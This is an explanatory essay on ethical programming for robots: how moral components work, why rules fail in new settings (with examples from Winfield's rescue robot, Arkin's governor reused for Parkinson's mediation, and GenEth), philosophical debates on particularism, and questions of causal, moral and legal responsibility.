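# Ethical programming for robots: whether it carries over to new settings, and who is responsible when it fails

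## What is ethical programming for a robot, and what counts as a new context?

Ethical programming for a robot is software meant to keep the machine's conduct morally acceptable. It ranges from a few rules written by an engineer to long lists of plain-English principles that a language model reads before the robot moves. Researchers in machine ethics usually build and test this software for one setting, such as a rehabilitation centre or a laboratory game. But a maker may sell the same robot to both a hospital and a hotel, or a family may take theirs to another country. It then matters whether the software still keeps the robot's conduct acceptable, and who is responsible for the harm if it doesn't.

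### Safe by design, or reasoning about right and wrong

Much of the field borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes four kinds of ethical agent. Any machine whose operation helps or harms somebody is an ethical impact agent, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A machine is an implicit ethical agent if its designers built ethical considerations into it, typically for safety or security. Examples include an aircraft alarm that warns the pilot of approaching ground and a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents have consciousness and free will, and ordinary adults are the prime example.

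Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and experts classify similar machines differently. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield counts a robot that halts when a person walks in front of it as implicit. He counts his own laboratory robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of each possible action and then applies harm-minimising rules. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) uses a stricter definition, under which a machine that only calculates which outcome has the best score is still implicit. A machine is explicit only if ethical considerations best predict what it will do and nobody can guarantee that it will do the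 ethical thing.

Some robots, though not most, have a moral component, a part of the software that judges or restricts the robot's actions on moral grounds. A sensor that stops a robot's arm when somebody steps too close is an ordinary safety device. Many reported robot accidents involve devices of that sort and no moral reasoning.

### From sensors to a decision

Most moral components follow roughly the same steps in the same order, which a small experiment illustrates. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) put two knee-high humanoid robots in an arena where two spots on the floor stood for buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played a person who did not know which button was right. The other robot knew, and it had the moral component.

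Sensing comes first: overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second. The software then turned those positions into a description of the scene. It compared the direction in which the "person" was walking with the direction of each button, and took the closer match to be the person's goal. Next came a list of five possible actions, namely doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. For each action the software predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the person would go wherever the helper pointed. Then it judged each prediction with a score:

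q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance between the person's final position and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 if the person ends up standing on the wrong button and more than 0.99 if they end up a metre away. If the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the component forced the robot to carry out the best one. The loop ran about once a second. In the trials the helper waved its arms towards the correct button whenever the person set off for the wrong one, and otherwise left the person alone.

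In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the systems that existed at the time and found that most could only veto or rank actions proposed by another part of the robot. A few systems can start an action themselves. For example, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) programmed a humanoid care robot for a rehabilitation centre with moral rules that can interrupt whatever the robot had planned and make it call a nurse.

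The second step, turning sensor readings into a description, is easy to overlook. Dennis and Fisher noticed that the published case studies either used very simple methods for it or supplied the description ready-made. Yet many of the assumptions about the original setting enter at this step. In the care robot's software, "the room is too warm" means 26 degrees Celsius or more, and the moral rules receive only a yes or no, not the temperature. Somebody picked 26 with a particular scenario in mind, and every later judgement about opening the door or calling off the exercise session depends on that choice.

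### Where the judgement comes from

Designers have three main ways of supplying the standard by which the component judges.

Designers can write rules by hand. The care robot has nine, each with a default and most with at least one exception. For example, if a diabetic patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why the patient cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, think this approach suits limited domains, where designers can predict the situations that will come up.

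A program can also extract principles from cases. In a system called GenEth, ethicists judge which of two actions is better. Each action has a score for features such as harm or privacy, and the program searches for a principle that ranks every pair as the ethicists did. The result, according to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), is complete and consistent with respect to the training cases. That guarantee does not cover cases outside the training set. Other systems learn from correction. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a robot that carries a parcel across a bridge. It passes a drowning person by until a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue.

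The newest method is to write principles in ordinary language and have an AI model interpret them. When somebody asked roboticists in 2009 about building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recounts this answer because language models have removed the obstacle. The researchers put a list of rules, called a robot constitution, in the model's prompt and ask whether a given instruction breaks any of them. Nobody has to define a word like "hazard" in code, but the model may misinterpret it.

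### The parts of a context

A robot's deployment context is everything about its working situation that can affect whether an action is acceptable: the task, the people, the place, the customs, the law and the robot's body. A moral component generalises if it gives acceptable judgements in contexts that nobody designed or tested it for. The parts of a context can change one at a time, even for a single household robot.

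Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes an imaginary robot in the home of Emma, who is 68 and can no longer fetch things or cook for herself. Suppose the robot's rule is to bring her whatever she asks for. That rule would suit many people her age, but Emma is an alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to quit, and she asks for a drink. The house and the task are the same as they would be for her neighbour, and only the person differs. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, put this case and a similar one about an over-eater to the public and got 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. They split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter, so the poll is weak evidence for any principle.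 It does suggest that facts a robot's camera can't detect, such as who bought the robot, can change what people will accept.

A new task can also create a new context, even if Emma herself hasn't changed. If her clinic asks the robot to keep her to a diet as well as fetch things, "bring whatever she asks for" becomes a bad rule for snacks too. In a starker example from Sermanet and colleagues, an instruction to cut a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but it is plainly wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

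A change of place alone can change how a robot should behave. If the robot goes with Emma to the library, it should speak more quietly there than in her kitchen. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) gives speaking quietly in a library as an example of a norm that a robot could learn to associate with a location.

Customs matter when two people need help at once. If Emma and a visiting grandchild both wake in distress, the robot must choose whom to comfort first. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tests language models on a very similar scene. It compares the models' choices with human ones from the Moral Machine Experiment, which collected about 40 million answers on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In every country ranked, people tend to prefer saving the young and the larger group, but the strength of these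 preferences varies a lot. On a scale from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest, the preference for the larger group is 0.68 in the United States and 0.00 in Japan. These are national averages about car crashes, and an average cannot settle whom the robot ought to comfort. Still, they give a designer reason to doubt that a default that feels natural in one country will feel natural in another.

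The law can change even when the physical setting does not. The care robot described by De Sanctis and colleagues shares a patient's medical data on request if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. If a legislature changes who may see health records, the robot can follow the same rule and still share data with someone who is no longer allowed to see it, because its list of authorised people is out of date.

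The robot's body is also part of its context. Another of the care robot's rules is to close the door before a training session if the patient cares about privacy. A replacement robot with the same software but no arms would correctly judge that the door should be closed, but couldn't close it.

Real moves usually change several of these parts together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change did the damage.

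### Three claims about transfer

Someone who reports that an ethical program "also works" in a new setting may mean that its software design, its moral content, or its tested reliability carries over. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The design of an ethical robot can carry over to very different settings. Dennis and Fisher describe an ethical governor, a module that checks proposed actions against explicit rules before the robot carries them out. Researchers first built it for autonomous weapons and later used the same basic architecture, without the rules about lethal force, to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. But Vanderelst and Winfield showed that the design alone does little to determine whether a robot behaves ethically. When they changed one line of their program so that the score counted the helper robot's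 own outcome, the helper went for the correct button itself and ignored the person. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, the helper steered the person to the wrong button. Both altered versions used the same prediction method and list of possible actions as the original.

Moral content transfers to a new context if its rules or principles still give acceptable judgements there. Dargasz argues that what her simulated robot learns applies in any context with the same morally relevant facts. That seems right, but someone first has to find out which facts are relevant in the new context, which may be the hard part. De Sanctis and colleagues say they assume their rules are complete for the context in which they defined them. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one universal constitution because they think rules need customising to local law, culture and administration.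 Writing about fairness in machine learning, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "portability trap" for the general mistake of reusing a solution from one social setting without seeing that it may mislead or do harm in another.

Reliability is measured by error rates. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a governor for a simulated robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the task, the program computes a risk score, and the arm moves to a safe pose if the score exceeds a threshold. They trained the model on a collection of everyday moral judgements and held back a fifth of it for checking. The model judged about 73 per cent of the held-back examples correctly, but it accepted roughly a third of the descriptions it should have flagged. Its loss, a measure of error, kept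 falling on the training examples while roughly tripling on the held-back ones, the usual sign that a model is memorising. The examples were all sentences from a single dataset, so the 73 per cent does not measure how often the governor would be right about a real arm in somebody's kitchen.

### Who is involved, and three meanings of "responsible"

A household robot involves several parties. A model supplier may provide the language model without knowing anything about the robot. The robot maker builds the machine and writes or chooses its principles. The supplier and the maker both count as designers. An installer sets the robot up in the building and may adjust values such as the 26-degree limit. The operator is the person or organisation that decides where the robot is used and for what, and could be a clinic or Emma herself. A bystander, such as the visiting grandchild, can get hurt without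 having agreed to anything.

Calling a party responsible for a harm can mean that it caused the harm, is to blame for it, or has to pay for it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues imagine a robotic floor cleaner that pushes a toddler down the stairs. The cleaner caused the fall, and Moor is willing to call a robot "causally responsible" in this sense. The consequence is that people repair or reprogram the machine. Someone is to blame only if they should have acted differently. The parents may carry much of the blame if the maker had marked the cleaner for supervised use only and they left it running alone near the stairs. If the maker knew of the danger and kept quiet, much of the blame is the maker's. Vanderelst and Winfield hold that responsibility for how robots behave must always lie with humans, because robots are tools.

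The law decides who pays for the harm, and it can require payment from someone who did nothing blameworthy. Under a negligence rule, a party is liable for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. The toddler's family would therefore have to show that somebody had been careless, perhaps by putting the cleaner in a house with stairs without checking how it behaved near them. The family would not have to show carelessness under strict liability, which makes a party liable for harm whether or not it was careless.

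Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think Moor's distinction matters for liability. A toaster that electrocutes its user has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability can deal with it. But they argue that if a machine relies on its own reasoning to behave well, one bad decision does not prove that the product was defective.

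## Why might a moral rule that works in one setting fail in another?

A robot's moral component evaluates only the description of a situation that the software builds from sensor readings. If that description leaves out something that matters, the robot will treat two very different situations alike, however carefully its designers wrote the rule.

### Two situations with the same description

A rule chooses the robot's action from the features that the component records about a situation. If two situations call for different actions but have the same recorded features, any rule that uses only those features, however clever, will make the robot do the same thing in both, and that will be wrong in at least one of them.

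A robot arm in a car factory might be programmed to freeze whenever a person is within one metre. The arm swings heavy doors, workers have no reason to stand near it while it moves, and a pause delays work by only a few seconds, so freezing is almost always right. If the maker then put the same arm on a wheeled base and sold it to a hospital to help nurses lift patients, the nurse and patient would always be within a metre, so the robot would freeze and never lift anyone. This safety rule involves no moral reasoning, but the same argument applies to a moral component.

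Tests in the factory could not have revealed the problem. Suppose that when somebody is within a metre, freezing is right in a fraction p of situations. A robot that always freezes in these situations is wrong 1 − p of the time, and one that always carries on is wrong p of the time. No rule based only on distance can have a lower error rate than the smaller of those two numbers. In the factory p is close to 1, so the freezing rule is almost always right there. If p is 0.1 on the ward, the same rule is wrong nine times in ten. The opposite rule isn't safe either, because one time in ten the robot would keep moving when it should have stopped.

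The designer can fix this pair of situations by also recording the type of site, so that the rule tells the robot to freeze in a factory and to move slowly and gently in a hospital. But a hospital may have a basement laundry where the robot shifts heavy crates, and a factory worker may get trapped under a part that only the arm can lift. The new rule is wrong in both cases, so the designer needs to add another feature, and probably another after that.

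Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, but one rule can cover millions of them at once. Missing features are a bigger problem, because a designer often learns that one is missing only when a situation turns up in which it matters. Sermanet and colleagues describe the common-sense constraints on household robots as "hard to exhaustively enumerate". Recording everything would give every situation a different description, but the rule would give no guidance in a new one until somebody decided which differences matter.

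### Open texture

Lawyers faced this problem long before engineers did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed it in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of general rules. He had already used the example in 1958 to distinguish a rule's "core" of clear cases from its "penumbra" of hard ones (Schauer, 2008).

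Hart didn't think more careful drafting could get rid of the penumbra, for two reasons. The first is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features, and we knew them all and every way they could combine, we could settle each case in advance, but we don't live in that world. The second is that our aims are partly unsettled, since nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for the children's fun before the toy car turns up.

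The designers of a factory robot arm never had to decide how much risk of a bruise is acceptable to get a patient out of bed, because the question did not come up in the factory. When the arm is moved to a hospital, studying the rule they gave it will not reveal their answer, since they never had one. Somebody at the hospital or the manufacturer has to decide.

Hart also offered a clue about which rules will carry over to new settings. Lawmakers can forbid killing with a simple rule because very few circumstances change how we judge it, and the exceptions are easy to state. They can't do this for carelessness because the situations that need care vary too much, so the law demands "reasonable" care and leaves courts to decide afterwards what that required. By this test, a rule against crushing people should carry over from factory to hospital much better than a rule about staying a metre away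 from them.

### Five causes of failure

A rule may fail in a new setting because it leaves out something that didn't matter in the old one. Suppose a robot offers guests peanuts after checking that the bowl is clean and that each guest is awake. Those checks are enough at a party where nobody has an allergy, but at a school the same rule could kill a child who has one. Sermanet and colleagues include serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy in their list of hazards.

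In other cases the component does measure something relevant, but only as a stand-in for what matters. The care robot for the rehabilitation centre treats 26 degrees Celsius or more as "too warm". Temperature is a good guide to whether the patient is overheating only while other conditions, such as humidity, stay roughly the same. In a damper climate a patient might overheat at 25 degrees, and the robot would not classify the room as too warm even though its thermometer was accurate. Hart warned lawyers against letting a few features of the clear cases decide every other case: "The rigidity of our classifications will thus war with our aims".

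Norms also differ between cultures, roles and legal systems. In one of Hart's examples, a father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. A robot doorkeeper that applied this rule to all places of worship would give offence at a synagogue, where men customarily cover their heads. It is helpful for an office robot to tell a visitor which room somebody is in, but a hotel robot that does so may endanger a guest. Some countries legally require passers-by to help a stranger in danger, while others mostly leave it to conscience.

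The same values can rank differently in different settings. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe a program that decides whether to switch off the lights in a house. Switching them off adds 1 point because it saves electricity. In the evening, it also subtracts 10 points for poor visibility, so the score is −9 and the lights stay on. At night people don't need to see, so nothing is subtracted, the score is 1, and the lights go off. If the program kept its evening weights, it would leave the lights on all night.

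Some effects appear only when many people or robots are involved. A delivery robot that stops whenever a pedestrian comes near would cause little trouble alone on a quiet street. But forty of them outside a station at rush hour would block the pavement and could force a wheelchair user into the road, even though each robot was following an acceptable rule. Even one extra person can make a rule fail. A laboratory robot that could rescue one endangered "person" sometimes wavered when there were two and saved neither.

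Better sensors can supply a missing feature or replace a poor proxy. They help less with setting priorities, because a person still has to decide, for example, how much privacy a hospital should give up for safety.

### Does the same fact always count the same way?

W. D. Ross thought that throughout morality, the weights of different considerations shift from case to case. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that several kinds of fact each create a prima facie duty, a claim on us that would settle what to do if nothing else morally significant were at stake. His list, which he did not insist was complete, covers keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial reason should break the promise if that would prevent a serious accident. The promise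 still counts, so they owe the friend some amends.

Ross thought there is no formula for balancing these duties. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He would still keep the promise, though he would break it for a much larger gain. He compared the final judgement to judging how beautiful a poem is.

Ross's view rules out a fixed ranking of duties. In *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, Hooker (1999) describes such a ranking: never do A, never do B unless it is necessary to avoid doing A, and so on. Asimov's laws have this form, since a robot must obey orders except where obeying would break the law against harming humans. If Ross is right, a robot can use his list of duties in both a factory and a hospital, but it can't rely on a fixed order of priority among them.

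Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that even the list carries over to new settings. Particularism is the view that good moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. His argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* starts from what he calls the holism of reasons, the idea that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. For example, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. It is usually good to be considerate, but the fact that wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate is no reason to wipe it.

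Suppose a household robot gives weight to whatever would please its user, and a boy asks it to frighten his little sister because he enjoys hearing her scream. A simple scoring program would count his enjoyment in favor of the act and refuse only if her fear outweighed it. A particularist such as Dancy would say that his enjoyment makes the act worse. Making the positive weight smaller wouldn't fix the program, because the weight should be negative here. If Dancy is right, designers can't assume that a consideration will count in the same direction in a new setting.

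### The generalist replies

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can answer many such examples by making the principle more precise. Hooker suggests that giving someone non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an act and that giving sadistic pleasure always counts against it. Similarly, keeping a promise always counts in favour if the promise was morally permissible and not obtained by coercion or deception. This is the same repair as adding "type of site" to the robot's features. On Hooker's view, a principle that fails in a new setting was probably missing a condition.

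Dancy objects that this process has no obvious stopping point. He adds that the longer principle no longer states a reason. My promise is a reason to act, but the absence of coercion is only what particularists call an enabler, a background condition that lets the promise count as a reason. In a later paper Hooker replies that the distinction is unnecessary and that particularism would not follow from it anyway. The distinction hardly matters for software, since the program has to check for coercion in either case and its designer needs to know whether the list of checks ever ends.

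In *Turning on Default Reasons*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge (2007) quote Dancy's claim that there is "no limit" to the properties that can matter, and a suggestion by his fellow particularist Margaret Little that even the colour of a shoelace might. They accept that shoelace colour can matter indirectly, for example if somebody has made a promise about it, but reject the idea that it could be a moral reason in its own right. They point out that writing morality down would look much more plausible if the possible reasons were finite and manageable in number.

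Wise people judge reliably in a wide range of new circumstances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McKeever and Ridge argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of background conditions determine in regular ways when they are. Moral principles can accommodate holism, the view that a consideration may be a reason in one setting but not in another, by mentioning those conditions. Kant, who was not a particularist, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

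McKeever and Ridge's argument is weakest in its assumption about wise people. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances, which would leave less for a finite set of principles to explain. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite list could still be far too long for a robot maker to write. Their view gives designers a reason to keep looking for missing exceptions, but no way to tell when the list is complete.

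Hooker also argues for principles on the basis of trust. A farmer must decide whether to help a stranger with her harvest in return for a promise of help next month. He knows nothing about her except her moral outlook. A generalist will give the promise some weight, and only a few kinds of fact could override it, whereas for a particularist any fact might cancel it. Hooker concludes that the generalist is the safer partner. Patients who meet an unfamiliar robot are in a similar position to the farmer, so the argument favours rules that they can know in advance. But it doesn't show that those rules will be right on the ward. Hooker notes that someone who would never break a promise would be the most trustworthy partner, but would sometimes act wrongly.

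### Does particularism make transfer impossible?

Dancy allows a person to think that a feature mattered in an earlier case and "so it might well matter here", and then to check whether it does. He objects only to concluding that it must matter. On this view, an old rule is still useful as a reminder of what to check. His particularism therefore does not show that ethical software will never work outside its first setting.

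Holism also doesn't imply that a given rule will fail in a given hospital. If holism is true, any consideration could count differently in some possible case, but some may still count the same way in every case that actually arises. Both sides generally accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. So whenever two situations share a description but call for different actions, some further fact distinguishes them, even if nobody has thought to record it.

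The most threatening particularist claim, which *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes, is that nobody can state "in finite terms" when a fact gives rise to a reason. If that is true, no finite list of rules is right in every possible case. But a robot on a hospital ward only has to handle the cases that come up there, and a finite list might be enough for those. The claim also can't mean that every finite system is bad at moral judgement, because human brains are finite and particularists think that people can judge well.

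Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends an intermediate position, a weaker particularism on which some considerations can count for an action in one context and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Dancy himself says that some reasons "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off. McKeever and Ridge doubt that this marks a deep difference between kinds of reason, but accept that it may be defensible as a practical guide. A robot that moves from a living room to a physiotherapy clinic could start by presuming that causing pain counts against an action, but it would then need to learn that the ache of a prescribed stretch may be part of getting better.

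If the particularist arguments succeed, they show that a finite list of rules that worked in one setting is not guaranteed to work in another, but they do not show that transfer is impossible. A particularist could still doubt that a machine has the skill that lets an experienced person see what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and only trials in unfamiliar situations could settle that.

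## How have hand-written ethical programs fared outside their first setting?

Few ethical robots have been tested at all, so there are few trials in unfamiliar situations. In 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics* that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all "with very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings". Three of the five give some idea of what happens when part of the context changes. A rescue robot had to deal with two people instead of one, researchers reused a governor for armed drones in therapy sessions, and a program that extracts principles from ethicists' judgements worked on four different subjects.

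### A second person near the hole

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs inside the robot while it moves. For each possible next action, the engine predicts what will happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.

*Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account of the work on Robohub, sets out the ethical rule. If the person will be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks any safe action. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the person least unsafe, even if that means risking a collision. Winfield notes that this closely matches Asimov's first law, which forbids both injuring a person and allowing harm through inaction.

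The danger in the trials was a virtual hole in the floor, and the team gave the ethical robot its position. A second robot, which had no information about the hole, played the human and drove straight at it. The ethical robot headed for its own destination on the far side until its engine predicted that the "human" would fall in. It then left its route and drove into the other robot's path. In every run, this triggered the other robot's ordinary collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

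The team then added a second "human" and changed nothing else. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66. If the robot had picked one person at the start, ignored the other and done as well as it did in the first trial, it would have saved 33.

The rule, as Winfield states it, refers to "the human" and compares actions by how safe that one person ends up. When two people are in equal danger, heading for either leaves the other to fall, so the actions tie and nothing in the rule breaks the tie. The rule also doesn't favour continuing a rescue already under way. The robot would start towards one person, detect the other and turn. The videos showed that it had time to save one of them but lost that time by turning back and forth. In the three runs where it saved both, it happened to finish the first rescue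 very quickly.

Winfield says there was no rule to settle the matter because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it, and because the team wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. The first is a good reason to stay out of the question of whom to save, but a less convincing reason to accept the 14 runs in which both people fell. A rule to choose one person at random and then finish the rescue would probably have prevented most of those failures without ranking one person above the other. The robot lacked both a moral priority and a way to stick to its choice, and no test with a single person could have revealed either gap.

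The software design has carried over more easily. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) proposes a general version called an Ethical Layer, which engineers can add to many existing control systems to evaluate a robot's actions before it carries them out. The knee-high humanoid that pointed its companion to the right button predicted and scored outcomes in much the same way, though it had a different body, dealt with a different danger and used a newly written score.

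### From the battlefield to the therapy room

A much bigger change of setting began with weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was the first to propose a practical ethical governor, and the US Army funded the work. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's version grants or refuses an armed robot permission to fire.

In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it is authorized to attack, and its control software proposes to fire. The governor turns the available information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target has been identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a list of constraints. One constraint, taken from the laws of war, forbids an attack if both statements are true. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor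 blocks the attack. Without that prohibition, the governor would still have allowed the attack only if an order required it, and would then have searched for a weapon and a release point that kept collateral damage within a set limit. The designers assumed that the drone could tell soldiers from civilians and supplied that information as part of the scenario.

In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Weng (2017) asked Arkin whether the framework could also be used for personal care robots. Arkin answered that making it generalisable was "the whole point of the architecture". He was much more cautious about the rules inside it. He said nobody could capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, so an armed robot should use the system only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building, with the few laws that matter there.

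By then Arkin's laboratory had begun to adapt the architecture he had developed for the military for use with patients. People with early Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers who see a blank face may misjudge what the patient feels. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin planned a robot that would use parts of that architecture to protect the patient's dignity while sitting in on conversations between patient and caregiver.

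In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin kept the two main stages of the earlier program. Software turns readings from microphones, cameras and a seat sensor into true-or-false statements, and a second module applies rules to them. They also kept the format for recording a rule, adding one field for the robot's response. The existing fields give the rule's type, its origin, whether it is active, a description in English and a logical formula. A person sets the "active" field by hand, whereas the guard formulas of later researchers switch rules on automatically in the context they were written for.

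They needed that field because a mediator can act in several ways, while the military governor had only one permission to give. If-then rules therefore replaced the constraints. The original governor evaluated the robot's own proposed attack, but the clinical version evaluates what people do and generates the robot's reaction. A mistaken veto usually stops the robot from doing something useful, whereas a mistaken intervention rule may make it scold a sick person who has done nothing to deserve it.

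The mediator had six rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual level | Suggests calming down |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many words that the software classes as offensive | Suggests calming down |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from "uh-huh" and the like | Suggests calming down |
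| No withdrawal | The patient's voice stays below a set level for too long | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
| Stay in the session | The seat sensor detects nobody for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety first | The scene matches a listed risk, for example one from the patient's medical history | Says that it isn't safe and asks them to stop |

Five of the six concern only the patient's conduct. A caregiver who shouted at the patient would not break any of them, which is strange in a system meant to protect the patient's dignity.

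Under the yelling rule, the robot measures the patient's average loudness during the first few minutes, then counts the patient as yelling if their voice stays more than a certain number of decibels above that average for more than a certain time. Shim and Arkin gave no values for these two thresholds and planned to set them by experiment. If the average is 60 decibels, the margin is 15 and the time is three seconds, the patient counts as yelling after three seconds above 75 decibels. In a quiet consulting room that may well mean anger, but at home the patient may be calling to somebody in the kitchen. And if a session opens with a quarrel, the average will be too high and the robot will miss the next outburst.

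The silence rule has the same weakness. A patient who says nothing for several minutes may be withdrawn if this happens in an interview, but may just be concentrating if the patient is counting pills. Shim and Arkin intended to use a task of the second kind, sorting a week's medication, in their evaluation. A patient with a weak voice could even register as silent while talking. Both rules use loudness to infer a state of mind, and how well that works depends on the room, the task and the illness.

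The source of the rules also changed, from humanitarian law to clinical advice. Arkin described the new sources to Weng as occupational therapy guides, and the rules on silence and staying draw on that literature. But according to Shim and Arkin's references, the main source for the three anger rules was a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. It advises staff to tell angry patients which behaviour is inappropriate, that it is not allowed and what will happen if it continues. The project therefore applied moral content from addiction treatment to Parkinson's care, in addition to moving a software design from the battlefield to the clinic.

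A specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's patients reviewed the rules and said the interventions, though drawn from medical literature, needed adjusting for these patients so that they didn't blame them. The specialist also said that safety should come before every other rule and that the robot should take more account of each patient's diagnosis. Shim and Arkin revised the system accordingly. This is good evidence that a local expert can catch rules that don't suit a new setting, and that the rules needed such a review.

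For the next evaluation, the team installed the governor on a humanoid robot and staged several scenes. Winfield and colleagues list four: yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety. In the safety scene, the robot might warn that the patient had reacted badly to a medicine before. According to the project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers recorded the scenes, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour.

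*Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* (Torres, 2017) reports mixed results from nine older adults. They liked the idea of a robot that put safety first, but disliked its commanding, critical tone, worried about privacy and asked whether both parties would have to consent. None of them wanted the robot to have the authority to judge patients, and one said they would "smack" a robot that told them to calm down. The specialist had already asked for wording that did not blame patients, so the first revision evidently had not gone far enough, at least for these viewers.

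Nine people can tell from a few videos that a tone is wrong, but not how often the yelling rule would be triggered by someone who wasn't angry. In February 2017, Arkin told Weng that tests with Parkinson's patients were still to come. The laboratory then returned to the moral content. In *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2018) drew a new model from the literature on conflict mediation. It treats a caregiver who looks away or raises their voice as a problem too, which fills the gap in the original six rules, but they had not yet validated it.

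### Principles learned from cases

People wrote the rules in the first two programs directly. GenEth instead looks for a principle behind ethicists' verdicts. It might seem better suited to new settings because it starts with no list of morally relevant features and builds one from whatever cases it receives.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates the method with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Each option gets a score on five features, in this order: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

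- Take control: (1, 1, −1, 0, 0)
- Leave the driver in control: (1, −1, 1, 0, 0)

The ethicists judge that the car should take control, so the program subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from the scores for taking over. The result, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), means taking over is two points better for staying in lane and two points worse for autonomy. The program stores this as a correct ranking and the reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as an incorrect one.

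A principle in GenEth is a set of minimum values for such differences. The program starts with minimums so low that every ranking, right or wrong, meets them, and raises them until no wrong ranking does. If a right ranking also fails, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. In the first driving case, for instance, a driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane, and the verdict is to leave the driver alone. From this the program infers that an action is preferable as long as it isn't much worse for autonomy. That clause doesn't cover the drifting driver, because taking over is right in that case but scores two points worse on autonomy. So the program adds a second clause, under which an action is also preferable if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane.

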